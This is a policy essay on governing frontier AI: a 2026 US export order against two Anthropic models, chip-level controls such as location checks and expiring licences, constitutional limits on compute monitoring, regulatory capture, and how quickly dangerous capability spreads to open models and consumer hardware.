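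The Commerce Department's letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used an "is informed" letter, which binds a company immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a federal rule. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

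In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found this framework plausible on its face but doubted that it covered everything in the order. Export law applies most clearly to model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only some of the company's foreign staff. Particular answers might count as controlled technology if they helped someone build an attack tool. But to justify banning all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers.

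Rozenshtein also thought it far from clear that using a model remotely is an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law did not already cover it. Mayer Brown adds that the department had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access was not an export. The regulation on military intelligence also applies only to particular countries, whereas the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians.

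Another problem was that the government had published no criteria for such orders. It reportedly had no plans to issue similar ones against other models with comparable abilities. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a decision to blacklist the company, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the new order. These facts don't prove that officials meant to punish Anthropic, but without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether they did.

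The department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Both models were available again the next day.

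By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also refused harmless programming requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt reports of misuse, and compute for testing. DW reported that a letter from Lutnick linked the decision to Anthropic's security commitments. No federal statute required these promises, though some extended work the company was already doing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on whether the department had the authority it used.

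### Why one company would have had to identify all its users

Few enforcement points are as concentrated as Anthropic was in June, when it could switch off a model worldwide in an evening. But it could not tell forbidden users from permitted ones, which is one test of a useful chokepoint. To obey the order without a shutdown, it would have had to ask hundreds of millions of people for proof of nationality, because an email address or payment card does not prove it. After the order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality.

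Even if only a few companies enforce a rule about who may use a model, they have to check the identity of every user, including those the rule permits. Cloud providers can avoid checking everyone only if they limit identity checks to their very largest customers.

Switching a model off for everyone requires no information about anyone, but it is the harshest use of the power. The exemption of 26 June was more selective and still needed little checking, since officials could approve organisations by name. However, it let the government decide which companies could defend themselves with the best available tool. OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, after sharing their names with officials. Giving access to everyone who is permitted to have it would be fairer to users, but it would require the most surveillance.

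Rules about what people do with a model also reduce their privacy. Anthropic's filters examine requests to Fable as they arrive, and the company keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the filters. It chose to do this before the export order. After the order, it also promised to give officials its reports on attackers before publishing them. Anyone worried about surveillance through hosting companies has more reason to examine the 30-day data retention than the order.

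The order may also have weakened the chokepoint by driving users away, since customers who can leave are harder to coerce. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order showed foreign governments and businesses they could lose access to American AI overnight, which gave them a reason to run open models themselves. They describe open models released over the next two days by the Chinese company Z.ai and the city of Rio de Janeiro as responses to the order. But the developers must have built those models earlier, so the order can have influenced only when they were released and how they were advertised.

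### Controls built into chips

A government could depend less on companies' cooperation if manufacturers built the rules into the hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, or speculative. Most of those deployable now are familiar measures, such as billing records, inspections and export controls. On-chip controls are less mature, and location checks are the closest to ready among them.

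To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message and gets its answer in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Its owner can add a delay to make it seem farther away, but to make it seem nearer, someone would have to extract the key that signs its answers and use it in Singapore. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.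 The H100 already has a protected area that could sign the answers.

Usage reporting needs a meter that counts the operations a chip performs. The H100 has counters for this too, but its designers meant them for debugging, and anyone who controls the firmware can access them. A tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, by an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to spread to enough chips. To measure a training run, officials would also have to add up the readings from all the chips involved without counting any work twice.

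A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless somebody allows it to continue. In the most detailed design, thousands of small security blocks each hold an allowance of computation that runs down with use. To refill the allowance, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs a licence for that number. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its circuits at the factory. The number is new each time, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. When the allowance runs out, the block disables a piece of logic that the chip needs.

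Each block would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that a block would need more than 40,000 to resist physical attacks. A milder design would leave an unlicensed chip running at 1% of its normal speed. In both designs the authority can disable a chip remotely by refusing to renew its licence.

| Control | What officials learn | What they can do to the owner | Ansari's rating |
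|---|---|---|---|
| Location check by signal delay | Roughly where the chip is | Nothing through the chip itself | Near-term in software |
| Tamper-resistant usage meter | How much computation the chip did | Nothing, unless the chip also has a cap | Needs research and development |
| Expiring licence | Possibly only that the chip asked for renewal | Stop the chip or slow it down | Needs research and development |
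| Remote disabling | Depends on the design | Stop the chip at a time they choose | Needs research and development; politically speculative |

These controls blur the distinction between enforcing a rule at a few points and enforcing it everywhere. Officials would deal with Nvidia, a few other designers and their factories, as they would for a sales register. But the control would keep working inside every chip after the sale, wherever the chip went. Unlike a sales register, which affects a buyer once, an expiring licence makes the buyer depend on the issuer for as long as the chip runs.

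Such a licence could also score very low on invasiveness, because a chip can renew it without reporting anything about its work. But that score counts the people observed and the facts learned about them, and leaves out the power to switch off other people's machines. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Ansari notes that even the International Atomic Energy Agency, the usual model for an AI inspectorate, cannot disable a country's nuclear plants.

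### A vulnerability required by law

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, objected in 2025 that on-chip controls amount to a mandated vulnerability. A law would require manufacturers to include a way for outsiders to interfere with a machine, and attackers might learn to use it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a similar argument that August, calling kill switches single points of failure. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers might avoid chips that the US government could turn off.

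Nvidia's example was the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. The example is imperfect because the chip's best-known flaw let users block the government's access but did not let strangers listen in. A better example comes from Greece, where intruders activated the wiretapping functions in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges in 2004 and 2005 and tapped about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. The manufacturer had designed those functions for lawful use by the police.

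The objection matters more for some functions than for others. An attacker who misused a location check would learn where chips are. That could be serious if the chips belonged to an army, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns, but the chips would keep running. An attacker who obtained the signing key for operating licences could keep smuggled chips working. One who took the licensing servers offline for long enough could stop every chip that depended on them, including those in hospitals and banks, without breaking into any of the chips.

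Some critics fear that location checks would lead to more intrusive controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill, which would require location checks, includes a clause that prevents it from being read as requiring kill switches. A later Congress could change that, but the risk is smaller if the hardware has no kill switch to activate.

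Designers have also proposed ways for chips to prove compliance while revealing little else. In one proposal, FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors the chip's instructions and data. It could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, or that a developer did not carry out a particular operation, without revealing the model or its data. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers recommend publishing the circuit designs so that outsiders can check what the processor does.

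A cheaper approach is confidential computing, which uses the protected areas that some AI chips already have. According to Ansari, these areas could not yet cover jobs spread across several chips, which includes every frontier run. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version of it is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

Ansari thinks a system could work even if it can be broken, as long as breaking it costs companies more than complying and tampering by governments leaves traces. Even a government with an excellent laboratory could not alter thousands of chips one by one. It would do better to plant a flaw in the design or at the factory. Such a flaw would affect a whole production run, so factories are attractive to saboteurs for the same reason they are useful to regulators, which is that production is concentrated there.

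These designs address the objection about privacy better than the one about power. A chip can keep its owner's work completely secret and still stop working when a government refuses to renew its licence.

### What the US Constitution would allow

Until such chips exist, officials who want to know what a customer is training have to ask the cloud company. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, distinguishes requirements to report objective measurements from demands for subjective assessments or encrypted data. Lu thinks a government could lawfully require a company to report how much compute a customer used, for how long, and who paid. Under the Supreme Court's third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give a company in the ordinary course of business, such as the telephone numbers they dial. A cloud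 company's billing records would probably fall under the doctrine too.

Training data and models are different because customers can encrypt them with keys that the cloud company does not hold. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase and argues that it supports a reasonable expectation of privacy. A private company can search its own systems without a warrant, but if it does so mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as the government's agent and apply the Fourth Amendment. Several appeals courts have allowed companies to scan for child abuse images because the companies chose to scan and the law only required them to report what they found. A company required by law to inspect training data could not rely on that reasoning.

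The First Amendment limits what a government can make a company say. Courts usually uphold duties to disclose undisputed facts if the burden is modest. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks, but did not explain how to judge what a model could do. Lu argues that this judgement is not purely factual, so courts might examine the rule more strictly.

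Lu is most critical of a duty to write software that decrypts customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and this duty would force a cloud company that promises privacy to write code that breaks the promise. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled the question.

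The argument about searches is the stronger of the two, though courts are divided on whether customers give up privacy by accepting a company's terms of service. The legal scholar Orin Kerr also argues that encryption does not create a reasonable expectation of privacy. The speech argument succeeds only if a court treats a decryption tool as expression, but many courts distinguish expressive code from purely functional code.

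Lu's distinction favours compute thresholds over rules about purpose. Lu acknowledges that this gives regulators less useful information, since the easiest things to measure may reveal little about the danger. The Fourth Amendment also protects people from searches, but not from losing access to a service. Officials searched nobody on 12 June, so this part of the analysis gives no grounds for objecting to what they did.

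### Whether the rules favour large companies

Ansari warns that central control over compute could let established AI companies capture the regulator and shut out academic and open-source researchers. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who want more regulation in the United States, accept that heavy-handed rules can entrench incumbents. A small company pays nearly as much as a large one for tests, lawyers and security staff. If compliance cost $5 million per model, it would add 50% to the cost of a $10 million training run but less than 4% to a 10^26 FLOP run, whose compute alone costs nearly $140 million.

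Large companies also help write the standards. After the June order, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. A common scale would have been useful in June, and the companies have invited others to join. But Anthropic is also setting up a team to watch for serious jailbreaks around the clock, and small developers would struggle to comply if the final standard required everyone to do the same.

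Companies in the supply chain can also affect one another through the flaws they report. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents it computing power and sells models of its own, and Amazon researchers wrote the report that led to the order. Amazon stood to lose money from the shutdown, so there is little reason to suspect that it wanted one. But a company with fewer ties to a rival might be tempted to report to the government every flaw it found.

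Anthropic responds to the charge of favouritism by arguing that a statute should apply the same rules to every frontier developer. Days before the order, Amodei had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Equal treatment would stop officials from singling out a company, but it would not make compliance equally affordable. A high compute threshold helps small developers more, because those below it bear none of the cost. Amodei conceded in July that Anthropic would gain from a ban on open competitors, so the company's support for regulation deserves some scrutiny.

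The events of June still fit the theory of capture poorly, because one of the largest developers lost its best products for almost three weeks. They are better evidence of the government's power over companies than of the reverse. Both kinds of power can exist at once if companies that depend on officials' goodwill try to earn it. Licences granted case by case give companies more reason to try than a published threshold does.

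### Limits that require no more surveillance

Congress could limit the power used in June without anyone collecting more information about users. It could require the Commerce Department to publish its criteria before restricting a model. Mayer Brown points to an existing temporary category in export law, 0Y521, in which the department could list the technical features it is concerned about. Every developer whose model has those features would then know about the restriction and be subject to the same one.

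The November rule on remote access to chips came closer to this than the June letter did. According to Morrison Foerster, the department released the rule's text three days before it took effect. The rule's numerical threshold applies to suppliers generally. Three days gives companies very little time to prepare, but a public text lets competitors, customers and members of Congress see what the government is demanding.

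Courts could also do more to check the department's orders. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so they can bring only narrower claims, such as that the department exceeded its powers. Congress could let a judge review the evidence within days, in secret where necessary. It could also make emergency orders expire after 14 days unless the department renewed them with written reasons. The June order would then have expired on 26 June, the day the department lifted part of it.

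Several governments could share power over chips, but much depends on what happens when they disagree. Ansari describes proposals that would require all members of a group of governments, or a majority, to approve a chip's operating licence. If the licence expires and all five members of a group must sign its renewal, any one of them can shut the chip down by refusing. If only three signatures are needed, shutting it down takes three refusals.

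Owners would be safer with a chip that kept working unless several governments signed an order to stop it. But an owner could then block the order by keeping the chip offline, so designers prefer licences that expire. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, and nobody has built a prototype.

A simpler safeguard is to leave out the off-switch. Officials could still use location checks to detect smuggled chips, but they would then have to act through customs, sanctions or the courts. This takes longer, but it usually gives the owner a chance to reply before the machine stops.

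## Will dangerous capability stay on hardware that is easy to watch?

Controls on chips and data centres work only while dangerous AI needs hardware that few people own. How long that lasts depends on three quantities: the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability, the cost of running a model at that level, and the delay before such a model can run on a gaming graphics card. People often quote one of these as if it were another. A fall in training compute weakens limits on training, but a fall in running costs can leave all the controls effective if the model stays on its developer's servers.

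### Training compute for a given ability

To measure how much training compute a given ability takes, researchers need a scale that stays useful for years. A single benchmark doesn't provide one, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, joined about 40 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each of about 200 models a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and chose the numbers that best fitted

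expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The steeper a benchmark's slope, the faster scores rise from poor to nearly perfect as models improve.

They then compared capability with the training compute of leading models, to separate gains due to better methods from gains due to more compute. They estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The estimate reduces a model's many abilities to one number, and it depends on benchmarks that developers can train for.

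A rough comparison of two models suggests that the figure is plausible. Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 2×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, did better on most tests with about 3×10^24. Training compute therefore fell about sevenfold, or about threefold a year. The rate for equal performance must have been higher, because DeepSeek-V3 was the stronger model.

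Developers who are catching up can move faster than those at the frontier, because they can train on a stronger model's answers and already know that the goal is reachable. One informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 estimated that the computing power followers need to reach a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That estimate deserves little confidence, because the results for individual levels of ability ranged from twofold to almost 30,000-fold. But even a critic of the method agreed that threefold a year is too low for followers.

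### The same model in five years

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take 10^26 ÷ r^5 in five years. If r is 3, that is about 4×10^23 FLOP, 243 times less than today. A developer could then train the model in 90 days with about 130 H100s, instead of the 32,000 in the earlier example. About 900 high-end gaming cards could also do it in that time, if each performed 6×10^13 useful operations a second, a little under 30% of the peak speed of Nvidia's RTX 5090.

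With the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues found, the divisor is 7,776 and the result is very different.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Training run after five years | H100s for 90 days | Gaming cards for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4×10^23 FLOP | 130 | 900 |
| Sixfold | 1.3×10^22 FLOP | 4 | 28 |
| Sixteenfold | 1×10^20 FLOP | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |

Nine hundred cards cost more than $2 million at 2025 prices and draw about 500 kilowatts, so their owner would have trouble hiding them from the power company. Twenty-eight cards cost $70,000 and draw about as much power as four electric ovens. They also have less computing power than 16 H100s, the threshold above which MIRI's draft treaty starts to count a cluster.

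The table's bottom row is a reason to distrust long extrapolations. A single gaming card lacks the memory to train a large model at any speed. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 32-gigabyte card can fully train a model with only about two billion parameters. Running the finished model at 4 bits takes half a byte per parameter. Some improvements in method also help only in large runs. But the table assumes that gaming cards stay as they are, and the RTX 5090 does this kind of work about three times as fast as the best card of 2020.

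A government that starts with a threshold of 10^26 and wants to keep stopping models of the same ability would have to lower it to 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft, after a little over four years at the threefold rate or about two and a half at the sixfold rate. The threshold would have to fall to 10^22 after about eight years at the threefold rate or five at the sixfold rate.

### What a falling price measures

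The price of using AI has fallen faster than the compute needed to train it. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) calculates the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*).

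Prices fall fastest for the newest abilities. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), a Chinese account of the same research, the cost of achieving a new record benchmark score falls by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows after two years. It also reports the researchers' warnings that some models may have been trained for the benchmarks and that three years of data are not enough to establish every trend. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower fall, between fivefold and tenfold a year, and attributed it to competition, better hardware and better algorithms.

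A model's price can therefore fall while it still needs the same hardware, for instance because the seller accepts a smaller profit. GPT-5.6 Luna is also a closed model. Asking it a question costs almost nothing, but the question still goes to a server where OpenAI can refuse it and a government can give OpenAI orders. Low running costs weaken a chokepoint only when the weights are available outside the company. A small firm with a few good servers can then sell answers that once required a large cloud company, and an attacker can afford to run the model thousands of times.

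### How soon outsiders get the weights

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open model, but it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so open models are probably further behind the true frontier than these figures suggest.

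The delay for hacking skills may be longer. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. But CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 in general ability, which puts it closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

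Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public and by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, sometimes without meaning to.

A model that is half a year behind the leading models can still do damage. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that governments can no longer limit strong hacking abilities to approved users, as they tried to do with Anthropic's Mythos.

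The largest open models need servers, and similar ability takes longer to reach a gaming card. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated the delay at a year or less, using four measures of performance. A copy of the study on Longterm Wiki gives 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be somewhat longer. If the estimate still holds, a good gaming PC in December 2026 can run a model that matches the test scores the best closed models reached between December 2025 and June 2026. That model is less likely to match their knowledge, because small models store fewer facts, and this could matter in a field such as virology.

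### Training spread over many sites

A developer who can't hide one large cluster might try to use many small ones, but communication between them is an obstacle. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes its own share of the data, and then the groups combine their results before the next step, which may be only seconds away. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each exchange takes about 20 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. A connection of one gigabit a second needs 160 seconds to carry that, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting.

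Newer methods reduce the number of exchanges. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains alone for hundreds of steps and then shares only the total change in its weights. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used a version of it in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

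which gives 6×10^22 FLOP. Up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s, worked on it at once across three continents. They spent 83% of their time computing instead of waiting for one another, and 96% when all of them were in the United States.

Covenant-72B, announced in March 2026, was then the largest run of this kind. Its developers let anyone join without approval and trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8×10^23 FLOP. The contributors mostly used servers full of data-centre chips. Runs on volunteers' own gaming cards have been smaller. In 2025 the company Pluralis let anyone with a 16-gigabyte card join a run to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model.

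Training Covenant-72B took about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP, and perhaps a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, which outsiders estimate at around 5×10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers also spread training over several sites, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra in 2023, but their sites are large data centres connected by fast private networks, and each is easy to find.

Spread-out training is a more serious problem for low thresholds. Under MIRI's draft, sites without fast connections between them count separately. Twenty such sites with 16 H100s each could together perform 10^24 FLOP in a little over 90 days, even allowing for some waiting, without any of them exceeding the limit. Each site's H100s would hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for a model of about 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. To train a larger model, the sites would have to divide it between them, which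 needs far more communication, or keep part of it in slower memory.

The owner would also have to buy about $10 million worth of chips, and good sales records might reveal the purchase even if nobody found the sites. A run that recruits volunteers has to advertise, so officials could join it. Spreading out a run is therefore better at evading searches for buildings than controls on the sale of data-centre chips.

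### What keeps the frontier on large clusters

When training becomes more efficient, the leading companies use the better methods on even more chips to get a better model, rather than saving the money. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for inference, but according to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models had already been growing about fourfold a year.

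Suppose the largest training run keeps growing fourfold each year while the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year. A year after a frontier run, the largest new run would be 24 times the size of the run needed to reproduce the old model. The leading models would still be trained in huge data centers. They also keep improving, with the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rising by 14 points a year since September 2024.

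This helps with rules aimed at whoever is ahead, but not with rules against a particular ability. A model that can design a pathogen is just as dangerous on a gaming PC after a better model appears. The better model may help defenders, but only if they can act on its output before an attack.

Heavy use also requires many chips. An RTX 5090 reads about 1,800 gigabytes a second. If a model has 15 gigabytes of weights and the card must read them all for each token, it can produce at most 120 tokens a second for one user. It can serve several users together, but it soon runs out of memory for their conversations. Someone who wants thousands of AI agents to commit fraud or write software at the same time still needs a data centre or many rented servers, though a person who wants one set of instructions does not. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in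 a year, which shows that companies expect agents to need a lot of hardware.

Owning a model also doesn't give anyone the means to train a better one. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the result of Moonshot's training run, but not the computing cluster that produced it. Users can modify the model with little compute and train a smaller one on its answers, but the next large advance has to come from someone with far more compute. An effective worldwide limit on frontier training would therefore slow the improvement of models on home computers. Those models would catch up with the last permitted generation within about a year and then improve only as fast as better methods allowed.

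### How long light controls could last

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how long light controls would work. In an online debate in 2026, one side argued that it is probably possible in principle to train a superintelligence on a laptop. But because today's methods waste so much compute, that side thought controls about as intrusive as nuclear inspections, such as a ban on AI data centres, might seriously slow progress for years or even decades. After that, it argued, only much more invasive controls could prevent superintelligence. The other side thought light controls could work for a century or more, because governments could also halt research on more efficient algorithms and chips. Governments could use that time to develop hardware that protects its owner's privacy but blocks dangerous programs.

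One participant guessed that a good future laptop would perform 10^15 operations a second, compared with 10^20 for a large training cluster today and 10^23 for one in the future. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, they would close the gap between the laptop and today's cluster in about 10 years. If they cut it sixfold each year, that would take about six years. For the future cluster, the figures are 17 and 10 years. These are close to another participant's guess that it would take 10 to 15 years before equipment too small to look like a data centre could train models beyond the current frontier. All these estimates assume that research continues at its present pace.

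The key question is whether algorithmic progress would continue if compute stopped growing. The optimists believe that this progress depends heavily on large companies and their growing clusters. One of them guessed that it would run at about a quarter of its speed without that growth. The AI Futures Model, a simulation built by forecasters, produced a similar result. Stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping it in 2029 delayed the arrival only to March 2031, so an early limit caused a much longer delay than a late one. These results are only as reliable as the simulation's assumptions about how much researchers gain from extra chips.

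The critics replied that many experiments need little compute, and that far more people would want to work on AI privately than on bombs. They also questioned the nuclear comparison. Inspectors monitor uranium and enrichment plants, but scientists have openly published research on lasers that might one day make enrichment cheaper. The authorities step in when somebody tries to build an enrichment system. An optimist accepted this and suggested treating AI the same way, by leaving related computer science alone but acting against a paper that doubles the efficiency of training. This would be much harder to enforce, because a reader can use a better training method immediately, without obtaining anything like uranium.

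The optimists proposed that AI chips costing more than $1,000 should run only programs signed by an authority. iPhones and game consoles already run only approved software, and few owners mind, but no law makes people buy those devices, and they can use an ordinary PC instead. The proposed rule might require no surveillance, but it would cover the better gaming cards, so the authority would decide which programs millions of people could run on them.

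Choussat favours a lighter check, similar to one in MIRI's draft, in which an inspector confirms that a data centre lacks the fast cables a large training run requires. The inspection reveals nothing about anyone's model. However, a country could still use its chips for research on algorithms, and the results would gradually undermine the limit.

The critics have the better argument about limits on chips alone. The optimists' figure of a century depends on governments also suppressing research, which is the most intrusive part of MIRI's draft. The optimists expect strong social disapproval to prevent much of the research, because few people would want to do it and nobody would fund it. That may be possible, but it is a prediction about public opinion, and chip inspections would not create the disapproval. One optimist saw about an 85% chance that curbing large-scale investment would be enough,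 but did not claim to have measured it.

### Which rules lose their chokepoint first

Rules that reserve a particular ability for approved users of a closed model, such as the order against Fable and Mythos, stay effective for the shortest time. Recent delays suggest that open models take two to ten months to match such an ability. Rules for hosts last longer because a large open model still needs servers after its release, but a determined user can evade them once a model of similar ability fits on a gaming card.

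| What the rule tries to do | What has to remain true | How long that is likely to last |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve an ability for approved users | No open model has the ability | Two to ten months |
| Keep an ability away from the public through hosts | No model with the ability fits on a home computer | About a year, perhaps longer outside benchmarks |
| Prevent anyone from training a model with a given ability | The training still needs a large cluster | Roughly three to eight years for a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
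| Watch the developers of the most capable models | More compute still produces better models | No clear end |

The first two periods start when the ability appears in a public closed model. The third depends on officials lowering the threshold as methods improve. A law that stays at 10^26 starts to miss models with this ability almost at once, since after one year at the sixfold rate a developer needs only 1.7×10^25 to train one. Legislators may want to raise the threshold to spare small companies when large runs become common, but the law would then miss these models sooner.

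Rules for the developers with the most capable models are the most likely to keep working, because those developers have strong reasons to keep buying chips. The rules would lose that advantage if someone discovered how to match the most capable models with a small cluster. Officials would probably learn of the discovery late, because reports from large data centres would not cover it.

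## Would enforcement spread to consumer GPUs?

A rule enforced at data centres or model hubs leaves people's own computers alone only as long as governments don't extend enforcement to them. If many people get around the rule, a government can tolerate them, repeal the rule, or enforce it in more places. So someone who accepts limits on AI companies may still fear that enforcement will eventually reach the graphics cards in people's homes.

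### How a mild ban can lead to a strict one

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defined a slippery slope as any case where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about one you oppose. The two decisions need not resemble each other. Gun registration might lead to confiscation by changing how people think about owning guns, or by giving the government a list of owners.

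Volokh calls one mechanism the enforcement-need slope. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of that part of the article, explains it with an imaginary vote on marijuana. Voters can keep the drug legal, ban it with light enforcement, or ban it with intrusive searches and strict penalties. Any change needs 55% of the vote. The table lists Volokh's six groups of voters, with a comparable view about AI models for each.

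| Share | Order of preference | A comparable view about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | No ban, mild ban, strict ban | Leave open models alone |
| 20% | No ban, strict ban, mild ban | A ban is a mistake, but a ban that people ignore is worse |
| 20% | Mild ban, no ban, strict ban | Clear the hubs, but stay out of people's computers |
| 10% | Mild ban, strict ban, no ban | Clear the hubs, and control computers if the only alternative is no ban |
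| 10% | Strict ban, no ban, mild ban | Enforce a ban everywhere or don't have one |
| 30% | Strict ban, mild ban, no ban | Do whatever gets rid of dangerous models |

If someone proposes the strict ban while marijuana is legal, only the last three groups vote for it, and it fails with 50%. A mild ban passes with 60%, because it loses the 10% who want strict enforcement or nothing but gains the 20% who want only a mild ban. Once the mild ban is law, strict enforcement also gets 60%, including the 20% who opposed any ban but dislike an ignored law even more. The voters can't easily go back, since legalizing marijuana again would get only 50%.

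Nobody in this example changes their mind. Volokh gives the real-life case of William Howard Taft, who opposed Prohibition because he thought it would be nearly impossible to enforce. Once it was law, Taft supported harsh enforcement. As Chief Justice, he wrote the 1928 opinion that let federal agents tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant.

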